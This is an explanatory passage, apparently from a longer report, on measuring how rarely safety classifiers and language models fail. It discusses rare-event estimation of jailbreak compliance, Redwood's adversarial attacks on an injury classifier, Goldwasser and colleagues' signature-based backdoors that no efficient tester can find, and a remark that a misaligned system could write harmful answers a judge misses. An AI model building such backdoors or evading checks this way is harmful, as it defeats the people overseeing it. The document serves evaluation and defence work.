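Srivastava works out how wrong an estimate can be in the extreme version of this problem. For example, a self-driving car may meet snow only rarely in testing and then go to an owner in a snowy region. As before, a safe model and an unsafe one differ only on a set of trigger inputs, here snowy roads.

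Let *ε* be the probability of a trigger in testing and *δ* its probability in use. Let *L* be the difference between the unsafe model's average loss on triggers and on other inputs, where loss runs from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the risk in use from *m* random tests has a worst-case expected error of at least

(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)^*m*.

Suppose triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs but 20% of inputs in use. Suppose also that the unsafe model fails on every trigger and on no other input, and that the tester runs 1,000 tests. Then *L* is 1 and the formula gives 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045, so the estimated failure rate can be off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average.

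The proof compares the safe model, which never fails in use, with the unsafe one, which fails 20% of the time. There is a 90.5% chance that none of the 1,000 tests contains a trigger, in which case both models produce the same results and the tester has to give the same estimate for both. Because the true failure rates are 20 points apart, that estimate is at least 10 points off for one of the models. If the two models are equally likely, the average error in this case is at least 5 points. Since this case occurs 90.5% of the time, the overall average error is at least 4.5 points, and the expected error for at least one of the models must be at least that large.

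This calculation understates the tester's average error, because it treats every estimate on the right side as exact. Any estimate's distances from 0% and 20% add up to at least 20 points, so its average error is at least 10 points when no test contains a trigger. That doubles the bound to about 9 points.

The theorem assumes that the tests are independent draws from the testing distribution, that the tester sees only the models' outputs and has no inputs from actual use, and that the two models behave identically except on triggers. It also assumes that their outputs on triggers differ completely, which is the easiest case for the tester. Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst-case models and that the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything like them. The difficulty mostly disappears if the tester can sample from actual use, since 1,000 such inputs would contain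 about 200 triggers.

For a tester who chooses each input after seeing the earlier results, the bound is (*εL*/4)(1 − *mε*), which with the same numbers is about 0.00002, roughly 2,000 times smaller. Srivastava gets this bound by scattering the triggers at random with a hash function, so on average they also make up a share *ε* of the inputs in use. As Srivastava remarks, this construction can't make triggers rare in testing and much more common in use. Doing that against a tester who chooses the inputs requires a cryptographic assumption. The result therefore doesn't rule out that a tester who thinks to test a car in snow would find its failures there.

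### Using the same sample again

Like the MIT pilot's ten reports, a random sample stops being a fair test once people use it to improve the classifier. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 1%, and a hand check of 1,000 messages finds ten errors. The team adds an exception for each of those ten messages and runs the classifier on the same sample again. It now makes no mistakes on the sample, so the zero-failure bound would put its error rate at no more than 0.30%, but its error rate on other messages is still about 1%.

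Rewording a prompt until the score improves is a milder version of the same problem. Recht and colleagues' results suggest that years of tuning did little harm to two large, widely shared test sets, but this is less reassuring for a team that rewrites its instructions to fix ten particular mistakes. The team can keep using the checked messages for tuning, but it needs a fresh random sample to compute a bound.

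Stopping when the results look good also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the true error rate is 0.5%, and a reviewer recalculates the exact 95% upper limit after every message, stopping as soon as it falls below 0.5%. Whenever the reviewer stops, the limit is too low. The chance of getting a limit below the true rate is at most 5% with a fixed sample size, but here it reaches about 11% within the first 1,550 messages and keeps rising if the reviewer is willing to check more.

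### Stopping rules after a repair

When a team repairs a classifier after finding an error, the reviewer has to decide how much the earlier checks still count. Suppose the classifier gets the 900th message wrong, the team repairs it, and it classifies the next 100 correctly. The reviewer can't claim 1,000 checks without an error, because the first 900 tested an older version, which made one error.

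Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, considered this question for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The aim was 99% confidence that it would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies, which takes about 4,600 tests in a row without a failure. One proposal was to repeat the whole test after any repair and ignore earlier successes. This is less cautious than it sounds, because it also ignores the failure, which is evidence that the software may be poor. If the engineers repeat the test often enough, the software will eventually pass even if the repairs achieve nothing.

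Littlewood and Wright instead count every test and every failure so far. They start from a uniform prior and assume that repairs leave the failure rate unchanged. The number of tests required depends on how they state the target:

| Failures so far | Total tests for 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Total tests for a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 uses |
|---|---|---|
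| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

If the software first fails on test 1,000, meeting the failure-rate target takes another 5,635 tests without a failure. If it first fails on test 4,602, meeting that target takes 2,033 more, fewer than in the original run of tests. The target for future uses is stricter and would take another 4,627 in this second case. Littlewood and Wright prefer the stricter target, partly because it directly concerns how the system will perform and partly because every failure makes the next run of tests longer.

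Suppose the software fails exactly once in 1,000 uses and the repairs change nothing. It has a 1% chance of passing the original test. If the engineers allow up to three repairs and restart the same test after each one, the chance rises to 3.9%. With up to three repairs, the chance is about 2.4% under the failure-rate target and 1.05% under the target for future uses.

The same approach works for hand checks. A reviewer who wants a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the error rate needs about 1,000 checks with no errors, or about 1,580 checks if one of them finds an error.

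Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that neither target accounts for the possibility that a repair makes the software worse. This is a serious concern for a classifier, because retraining it to correct one label can change many others. But under the stricter target, the repaired version must always pass more tests without failure than were originally required, so its own results would be enough even if the earlier tests were ignored.

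### Checking again in use

The most direct way to guard against changes after the first check is to check fresh samples from actual use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and a review of 87 papers for the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They conclude that controlled tests before release can't account for real-world conditions. They call for repeated testing after release, but found no trusted standards for how to do it and list how often to test as an open question.

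The right amount of checking depends partly on how small a change the reviewer needs to notice. Suppose they check 1,000 random messages a month and investigate whenever they find six or more errors. At the running example's error rate of 0.2%, they will get a false alarm about once every five years. If the rate rises to 1%, they have a 93% chance of noticing within a month. If it only doubles to 0.4%, the chance is 21% each month, so they will take nearly five months on average to notice.

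Software can also compare new messages with old ones without anyone labelling them. But *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic content, points out that a statistically detectable shift doesn't always make a system less safe. So a reviewer still has to check some of the new messages by hand to find out whether the classifier is making more mistakes.

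## Failures too rare for a sample to contain

If a classifier makes no errors in a thousand random checks, the zero-failure bound limits its error rate to about 0.3%, which still allows about three million errors over a billion uses. A service may be able to tolerate three million ordinary mistakes, but some failures do serious harm even when they are very rare. Suppose ten of the 1,000 misses in the running example are threats of violence, which is one missed threat per 100,000 messages. A random sample of 1,000 messages then has a 99% chance of containing no missed threats, while a billion similar messages would contain about 10,000.

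Random sampling still works for failures this rare, but the number of checks grows as the rate falls. In this table, the reviewer spends ten seconds on each message and works 1,800 hours a year:

| Errors allowed in a billion uses | Checks needed, all without errors | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000,000 | 1,000 | 3 hours |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 83 hours |
| 1,000 | 3 million | 4.6 years |
| 1 | 3 billion | 4,600 years |

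### Ten billion hours of testing

Engineers have traditionally required life-critical software, such as flight controls, to have a failure probability of between one in ten million and one in a billion over a mission of one to ten hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, calculates how long it would take to demonstrate this by testing. Software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10^10 hours. A single copy would take about 1.14 million years to fail, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the software is at least this reliable would take about three times as long, with no failures.

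Engineers hoped that reliability growth models would let them establish low failure rates with less testing. They test a program until it fails, repair it and test it again, then fit a curve to the falling failure rate to predict the rate of the latest version. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, 11% after the second and 0.08% after the sixth. According to the fitted line, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value.

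Butler and Finelli extended that line to the rate the flight software would need, which is about 3 × 10^−15 per input if the program handles ten inputs a second. Engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate. But they can find a bug only after it causes a failure, and the 23rd would cause one only about once in 10^14 inputs, which would take 340,000 years at ten tests a second. For the experiment's other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the trend continues unchanged for more than eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data.

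Another proposal was to run several separately written programs and let them outvote a faulty one. If two classifiers each miss one threat in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both miss one threat in a million. If they share 1% of their mistakes, both miss about one in 100,000. Butler and Finelli object that experiments cannot establish independence at very low failure rates, because that would take as much testing as measuring the combined rate directly.

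Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input an hour needs about 32 years of testing to meet the same requirement. One that receives an input a day needs 1.3 years, and one that receives an input a month needs 16 days. They doubt that this helps much in practice, because systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one. Someone also has to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program.

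A message classifier fits the exception better than flight software does. It can label a message in a fraction of a second, and many copies can run at once, so running it three million times is easy, but judging three million labels is hard. A tester who wants to show that the failure rate is very low with fewer judgements has to assume something about how the classifier fails, unless there is evidence, such as a proof, that it is perfect.

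### Sampling where failures are more common

The uneven samples discussed earlier, which concentrated on messages near the classifier's threshold, are a simple form of importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a distribution *q* in which failures are more common than in the real distribution *p*, then weights each failure by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). If an input is 50 times as likely under *q* as in real use, a failure on it counts as a fiftieth of a failure. The estimate from *k* draws is

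(1/*k*) × Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ),

where *f*(*x*) is 1 if the classifier fails on *x* and 0 otherwise.

Like the earlier weighted estimates, this one is right on average as long as *q* gives some chance to every input on which the classifier can fail. In practice the tester also has to assume that *q* gives a reasonable chance to every important kind of failure. Suppose half of all failures are of a kind that *q* makes a thousand times rarer than in real use. Nearly every run will miss those failures and produce an estimate of about half the true rate. Because these estimates will agree with one another, the tester will see no sign of the error in the results.

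*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that learns a suitable *q* for school mathematics problems. ("Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one error in 100,000 runs. Measuring that error rate to within about 10% by plain sampling takes around ten million runs.) Each problem is a template with blanks for names and numbers. The program starts with every value equally likely, then makes the values that appear in the failures more likely, and repeats. This works because the failures cluster around particular values. For one model, 82% of the failures on a juggling problem occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

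This approach needed up to 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling. Kim and colleagues had already run the models on every version of each problem, about 100,000 per template, so they could compare the estimates with a known rate. But most of the error rates they measured were between 0.01% and 0.1%, well above the 0.001% that five nines allows, and they left out cases with too few failures to measure. The program also can't start learning until a run fails. If one run in 100,000 fails, a first batch of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of containing a failure.

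A language model that picks its words at random can also fail rarely on a single prompt, for example by refusing a harmful request thousands of times and then complying. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer to each, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

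One method estimates the rates of rare failures by adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version of it. It then samples answers from the unsafe version and weights each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe one. This matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and assumes that the unsafe version does harm in the same ways as the original.

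The rates that Angell and colleagues used for comparison were themselves estimates from 10,000 samples per request. If ten of those samples are harmful, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If none are, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%. The comparison left out requests with no harmful samples. The method produced an estimate of five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, which is too low for the experiment to confirm. That estimate is also a poor guide to how the model will behave in use, because one of 25 harmless-looking rewordings of the request raised it to 0.15%, about 300 million times higher.

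### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris described in 1951, replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. It requires a measure of how close each input comes to causing a failure. For a classifier, this could be the wrong label's score minus the right label's score.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often random prompts make a model write at enormous length. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they counted an answer of 20,000 tokens or more as a failure. They ran 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 that produced the longest answers, all of at least 878 tokens. They then made small random changes to those prompts, rejecting any change that took the answer below 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts above that level. The top 100 of these reached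 1,719 tokens, and the top 100 of the next thousand reached 8,118. In the last group, 335 out of 1,000 reached 20,000. The estimated rate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%.

This took 3,700 runs. The same number of plain random prompts would have produced about one failure.

The changes have to keep the prompts that pass the cut-off in the same relative proportions as in the original distribution, or the multiplication gives the wrong answer. The method also assumes that the score rises on the way to a failure and that small changes can reach every region where failures occur. Srivastava's unsafe model behaves exactly like the safe one except on its triggers, so its score would not rise before a failure.

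In four cases where plain sampling was practical, the average of five splitting runs fell inside plain sampling's 95% interval. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates. Their prompts were strings of tokens chosen by a mathematical rule because this made small changes possible. Using a different model to construct the strings changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, so the figures can't be used as failure rates among real users.

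An earlier test had a better standard of comparison, because formal verification had already settled the correct answers. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied splitting to a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of the 500 properties the network was meant to satisfy, verification had shown that it could violate 172. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. Plain sampling with 10^10 inputs missed eight of the 172. For the more common violations, where plain sampling was reliable, the two methods gave matching rates.

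This is good evidence that splitting can find very rare failures, at least in a network with six inputs. Webb and colleagues also tested larger image classifiers, and the results again agreed with plain sampling wherever plain sampling could produce an estimate. But the program returns zero when its running estimate falls below a chosen threshold, so a result of zero doesn't prove that no violation exists. Webb and colleagues also warn that the method may be unsuitable when someone is deliberately searching for failures, because even an extremely rare failure could matter then.

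Often nobody knows what to use as the score. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that represents inputs as points in a space learned by a neural network and scores each one by how close it lies to known failures. On slightly altered images of handwritten digits, a million plain samples per image gave an average failure rate of 0.403%. The program's best versions came within 0.001 percentage points of that on average, while an ordinary version of splitting estimated 0.96%. The test compared the program with a well-measured rate, but failures at 0.4% are common enough for plain sampling to measure.

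Their test on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, is much weaker evidence. The attacks succeeded between 5% and 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues converted these into rare-event rates by multiplying them by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as one in 1,000. Their estimates differed from the resulting reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28% in either direction. The same safety classifier, Llama Guard, supplied the representation and labelled which answers counted as jailbreaks, so any jailbreak it missed was left out of both the estimate and the reference rate.

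The program first estimates how often an input falls in a region near known failures, then converts this into a failure rate:

failure rate = rate of falling in the region × precision/recall.

Precision and recall here are measured on labelled examples, with inputs in the region counted as flagged. When Wang and colleagues switched to a different style of attack but kept the old precision and recall values, the error was about 42%. It fell to 2.9% when they measured both again on the new attacks.

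The paper also proves that, under an assumption about the estimates at each stage, the final estimate has a 95% probability of being at most 20 times the true rate. This limits overestimates, but someone vouching for a classifier needs protection against underestimates. An estimate of one in a million would satisfy the guarantee even if the true rate were one in a thousand.

### Extrapolating from more common events

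Importance sampling and splitting both need to produce some failures. Other methods measure something more common and extrapolate from it to estimate how often failures occur. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with importance sampling on three small language models. Each method estimated how often a random input would make a model choose a particular next token, for tokens with true probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs per case, then gave each method about 65,000 model runs.

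The main extrapolation method, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the model's activations just before it outputs a token. It splits each sample's activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the token whose probability is being estimated. This gives the right answer if the two parts vary independently. A simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between that token's score and the highest score.

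For the largest of the three models, the average squared errors on a logarithmic scale correspond to these typical errors:

| Method | Added assumption | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with a guided search | The search reaches the inputs that produce the token | 5-fold |
| Importance sampling, each position separately | The effects of the input's tokens roughly add up | 7-fold |
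| Quadratic logit decomposition | Two parts of the activations are independent | 9-fold |
| Bell curve | The gap between scores follows a bell curve | 12-fold |
| Best constant guess | None | 14-fold |

The constant guess stands in for plain sampling, which would nearly always have found no cases. Importance sampling did best, and every method beat plain sampling, though the bell curve barely did. All of them benefited from an adjustment that Wu and Hilton fitted using the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester would not normally have.

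They still see a case for extrapolation, because it can work where no search will find a failure. For example, a program might output a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled number that nobody can predict without running the program. Finding an input that gives one particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate if the outputs are treated as random. In their experiments, though, more samples improved the decomposition's estimates only up to a point, because the two parts of the activations were not really independent. Later work on mechanistic estimation tries to make better use of a model's internal structure.

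Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. For each prompt, they measure the probability *p* that the model produces a particular harmful output, even if that probability is tiny. They convert it to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Their assumption, which they take from the statistics of extreme values, is that among the highest scores the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above *ψ* falls in a straight line:

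ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set. The highest score to expect among *n* prompts is the one that a share 1/*n* of prompts exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives

*Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*,

and exp(−*e*^(−*Q*(*n*))) turns this back into a probability.

Suppose the top 1% of prompts each have a probability of at least 10^−6, and the top 0.1% at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore have a probability of about 1.7%, although no prompt in a test of 1,000 came close to that.

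To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts asking about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast from as few as 100 of these to as many as 90,000, nearly three orders of magnitude, and compared the results with what the larger sets contained. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal curve to all the test prompts instead of only the highest ten. These are the average errors, converted from logarithms:

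| Quantity forecast | Straight line through the highest ten | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any prompt | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 6-fold to 7-fold | 2,000-fold to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 prompts) | 20-fold | 300-fold |

A few very bad forecasts raise these averages. When the method used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. It underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

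In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed sentence, which can be calculated exactly from the model's output probabilities, so they could check the forecasts against known values. A real deployment might involve billions of prompts, far beyond the range they tested. The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so they don't account for users who change their approach after a refusal. The method can't apply directly to a classifier that always gives the same message the same label, since *p* is then either 0 or 1. A tester would have to use the classifier's internal score instead and assume that its highest values follow a similar line.

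In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request by extrapolating from a less safe version of it. They blend the outputs of the two versions in varying proportions and measure how often each blend complies. They found that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share grows. Suppose a blend with 60% of the original complies 10% of the time, and one with 70% complies 1% of the time. The line then predicts 0.001% for the original itself. If the rate levelled off at a share of 90%, the true figure would be 0.01%, ten times higher.

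They call this method logit path extrapolation and tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, using requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The method predicted which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. It did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it also beat importance sampling. But this main test measured how well a method separates the two groups of requests, and a method could do that well while still being wrong about every rate by a factor of ten. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold in other settings.

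### What people can still check by hand

Almost none of these experiments relied on human judgement. Kim and colleagues knew the answers to their mathematics problems, Wu and Hilton's program only checked which token scored highest, and Eshra and colleagues measured length and repetition. To recognise harm, the researchers used another language model. The comparison rates in Angell and colleagues' study needed about 3.1 million judgements for each model tested. At ten seconds per judgement, one person working full time would have taken nearly five years per model.

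When failures are rare, an automated judge's false alarms can far outnumber the real failures, just as a human reviewer's can. Importance sampling has the same problem, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the model's answers, rightly or wrongly. It can even magnify a single mistake. The original model is much more likely than the unsafe version to give an ordinary refusal, so that refusal gets a large weight, and one wrongly flagged refusal can outweigh many real failures.

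For an estimate based on 500 samples, rereading the flagged answers takes a person at most an hour and a half. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the judge missed. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful answers that a judge would not recognise.

The same limit applies to the missed threats in the running example. Suppose a splitting program finds that 20 messages in every million lie in a region where missed threats seem likely. The reviewer reads 200 random messages from that region, taken from a large enough archive, and finds 90 missed threats. The exact 95% interval for the share of missed threats in the region is about 38% to 52%. If the rate of 20 in a million is accurate, a billion messages contain between 7,600 and 10,400 missed threats in that region. Finding 90 missed threats by sampling from the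 whole archive would have taken millions of checks.

So 200 hand checks can show that the classifier misses at least several thousand threats in a billion messages, but they don't measure how many it misses outside the region. The reviewer could assume that there are hardly any, or estimate the number from the recall on known examples, but new kinds of threat may not resemble those examples. Without such an assumption, the reviewer has to sample the remaining messages at random, and it would still take three million checks to rule out more than 1,000 missed threats per billion there.

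## Inputs chosen to make the classifier fail

All the estimates so far, including those for very rare failures, depend on how often each input turns up in ordinary traffic. Someone who wants to get a harmful message past the classifier can try one wording after another until something gets through. They need only one failing input, however rarely it would occur in that traffic.

### Why a bound for ordinary traffic doesn't carry over

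Let *D* be the distribution that the reviewer sampled, *Q* the distribution of the opponent's messages, and *F* the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The error rate is *D*(*F*) in ordinary traffic and *Q*(*F*) under attack. If no input is more than *M* times as likely under *Q* as under *D*, then

*Q*(*F*) ≤ *M* × *D*(*F*),

because each input in *F* adds at most *M* times as much to *Q*(*F*) as to *D*(*F*). After 1,000 checks with no errors, the limit on *D*(*F*) is 0.30%. If *M* is 10, the limit on *Q*(*F*) is 3%. Once *M* passes 334, the limit goes above 100% and rules nothing out. An opponent who keeps sending one text that would turn up once in a billion ordinary messages has an *M* of a billion.

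Checking more messages doesn't solve this. If the inputs in *F* have a total probability of 10^−20 in ordinary traffic, no practical random sample will contain one, but an opponent can still search for one.

Opponents can also make many attempts. The classifier in the running example misses 10% of harmful messages. If every rewording of a message had an independent 10% chance of getting through, 29 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. With a miss rate of 0.1%, it would take about 3,000 attempts, which a program could make quickly. These figures come from the same equation that gave the number of hand checks needed to find an error. Rewordings of one message are not independent, so some messages might never get through this way. But an opponent who learns from each blocked attempt can also succeed in far fewer attempts.

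### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for failures in the same classifiers both by random sampling and by deliberate attack. They used a harmless task as a stand-in for a catastrophic one. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and the classifier had to block any continuation that introduced a physical injury to a character.

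The team trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each consisting of the three sentences and a continuation. It then ran three rounds of adversarial training, which means finding inputs that a model gets wrong and training it on them. These rounds added 1,492 attacks that people wrote by hand, 12,514 automatic paraphrases and 4,904 attacks that people wrote with the help of a software tool. The team set the final classifier's threshold very low, so that it blocked any snippet with a score above 0.18%. This blocked about a quarter of harmless snippets, but people who compared filtered and unfiltered continuations liked them about equally.

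To measure the miss rate, the team collected 100,033 new snippets without selecting for injuries. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. They found 2,447 injurious snippets, and the final classifier missed two of them. The exact 95% interval for its miss rate is 0.01% to 0.30%.

A count this low depends heavily on the labels. If the labellers had overlooked another 25 injuries, about 1% of the total, and the classifier had passed five of them, it would have made seven misses instead of two. A miscommunication with the labelling company also left the labellers without an "unsure" option, so they had to label every borderline snippet as either containing an injury or not.

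The team then paid contractors to attack the classifiers. Those using the tool attacked a randomly assigned classifier each day without knowing which it was. Two other contractors checked that each successful snippet contained an injury.

| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 2,447 random injurious snippets | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless snippets blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |
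| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

A person checking random snippets that the final classifier had passed, at ten seconds each, would have needed about 100 hours to find one miss. A contractor with the tool could have found about 230 in that time. But those 230 would not give an estimate of the miss rate, because nobody knows how likely a contractor was to think of each snippet, and that probability is needed to weight them.

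The random sample barely distinguished the classifiers. One of the two intermediate versions missed three snippets, and the other three versions missed two each. Retraining did double the time an attacker needed to find a failure, to 26 minutes. That is still not much protection, since a contractor at that rate would find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day.

Most of the remaining failures probably existed before retraining. Attacks that worked on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that retraining removed some weaknesses without adding many.

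The attack times also depend on who attacked and what they were looking for. Contractors tended to submit borderline injuries, while the researchers used the same tool with different strategies and produced more blatant ones. After publishing the paper, one researcher took about 40 minutes to construct a graphic injury that the classifier passed.

The Redwood team later said that its first public account had been too positive. It had hoped for a classifier that, as far as anyone could tell, never passed text describing an injury, and it fell well short of that. The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks it had trained on. It also thought the results didn't show that adversarial training can't work, because poor choices in the training process could explain them.

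The team added that adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random snippets, but the sample was too small to establish that. If retraining had halved the true rate, from an average of two misses per sample of this size to one, the retrained classifier would still have had a 26% chance of making at least two misses.

These times are not a guide to current classifiers, because the model had only 304 million parameters and Ziegler and colleagues expected larger ones to do substantially better. They also expected the basic problem to remain in larger models, because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

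### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

The Redwood contractors were looking for accidental weaknesses left over from training. A dishonest developer could add a weakness on purpose and make it much harder to find.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on a random sample of applications. But the company may have built in a backdoor, a hidden way to change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input. It could then sell applicants a service that changes a few details of their forms, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

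A simple backdoor works like a password. The classifier computes a 128-bit code from each input and compares it with a secret code. If the two match, one further bit of the input sets the label, and otherwise the classifier behaves normally. Someone who knows the secret can make any input match by changing at most 128 of its bits, plus one more to choose the label. For anyone else, the chance that a given input matches is 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39. The billion reviewers imagined earlier, who made 3 × 10^34 checks between them, would have about one chance in 11,000 of triggering it.

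Anyone who read the classifier's code could find the secret and use it, so Goldwasser and colleagues replace the password with a digital signature. A signature scheme has two keys. The private key produces a signature for a message, and the public key verifies it. The backdoored classifier contains only the public key. It treats each input as a message *w*, a requested label *y* and a possible signature *σ*:

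- if *σ* is a valid signature for (*w*, *y*), the output is *y*;
- otherwise, the output is whatever the original classifier would give.

The backdoored and original classifiers can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Finding such an input without the private key would mean forging a signature, so if forgery is infeasible, a tester without the key cannot feasibly find a difference. This holds even if the tester chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers, has read the code, and knows exactly what the trigger looks like.

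The theorem covers every tester that runs in polynomial time and can only submit inputs and see the answers. Such a tester is almost equally likely to call the classifier backdoored whether or not it is. The difference between the two probabilities shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter, which sets the length of the signature.

The theorem assumes that secure signature schemes exist. They do if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the existence of such functions. The input also has to be long enough to hold a signature, so the theorem doesn't apply to a form with a dozen yes-or-no boxes.

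The backdoored classifier is like the earlier function *g*, which differed from *f* only on an input that nobody had checked. A dishonest developer can build such a function deliberately, which weakens the objection that ordinary training would hardly ever produce one. The same objection applies to Srivastava's worst-case bounds. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that anyone has built such a backdoor.

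It also doesn't rule out detecting the signature backdoor by inspecting the network, which Goldwasser and colleagues say may be possible. They also prove that some backdoors stay hidden even from an efficient tester who sees all the weights and training data, but only for particular kinds of network with one hidden layer, and under different cryptographic assumptions.

A hand check of a random sample bounds the backdoored classifier's error rate as reliably as the original's. If the original has an error rate of 0.2% in ordinary traffic, the backdoored one has practically the same rate. Sampling from actual use might also reveal the backdoor once people start using it. If 1% of the bank's applicants had bought the service, a random sample of 500 real applications would include about five of their forms, and a loan officer could notice that the classifier had approved bad loans. The sample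 would almost certainly miss the buyers if they were only one applicant in a million.

### Separate results for ordinary traffic and expert attack

Developers of safeguard classifiers can measure false alarms on ordinary traffic, but they need people to attack the system to learn how well it resists attack. Anthropic reports the two results separately for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates the classifiers' training data from a set of written rules, called a constitution.

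*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, which flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The trial recorded what the classifier would have blocked. Every false alarm is a flag, so at most 0.05% of that month's queries were false alarms, and nobody had to read any messages to establish this limit.

The figure gives little information about precision and none about how many harmful queries the classifier misses. If one query in 100,000 were harmful, a classifier that flagged 0.05% of traffic would flag 50 queries in every 100,000, and at least 49 of them would be false alarms.

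Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. But the earlier figure was an increase in refusals rather than a total rate, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the increase was not statistically significant in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from 0.073% to 0.05% is about 32%, although the two rates were measured in different periods.

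The second kind of evidence came from outside experts who tried to find universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards on a range of forbidden questions. They had eight target questions, with rewards of up to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They called it universal if it did so for all eight.

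| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
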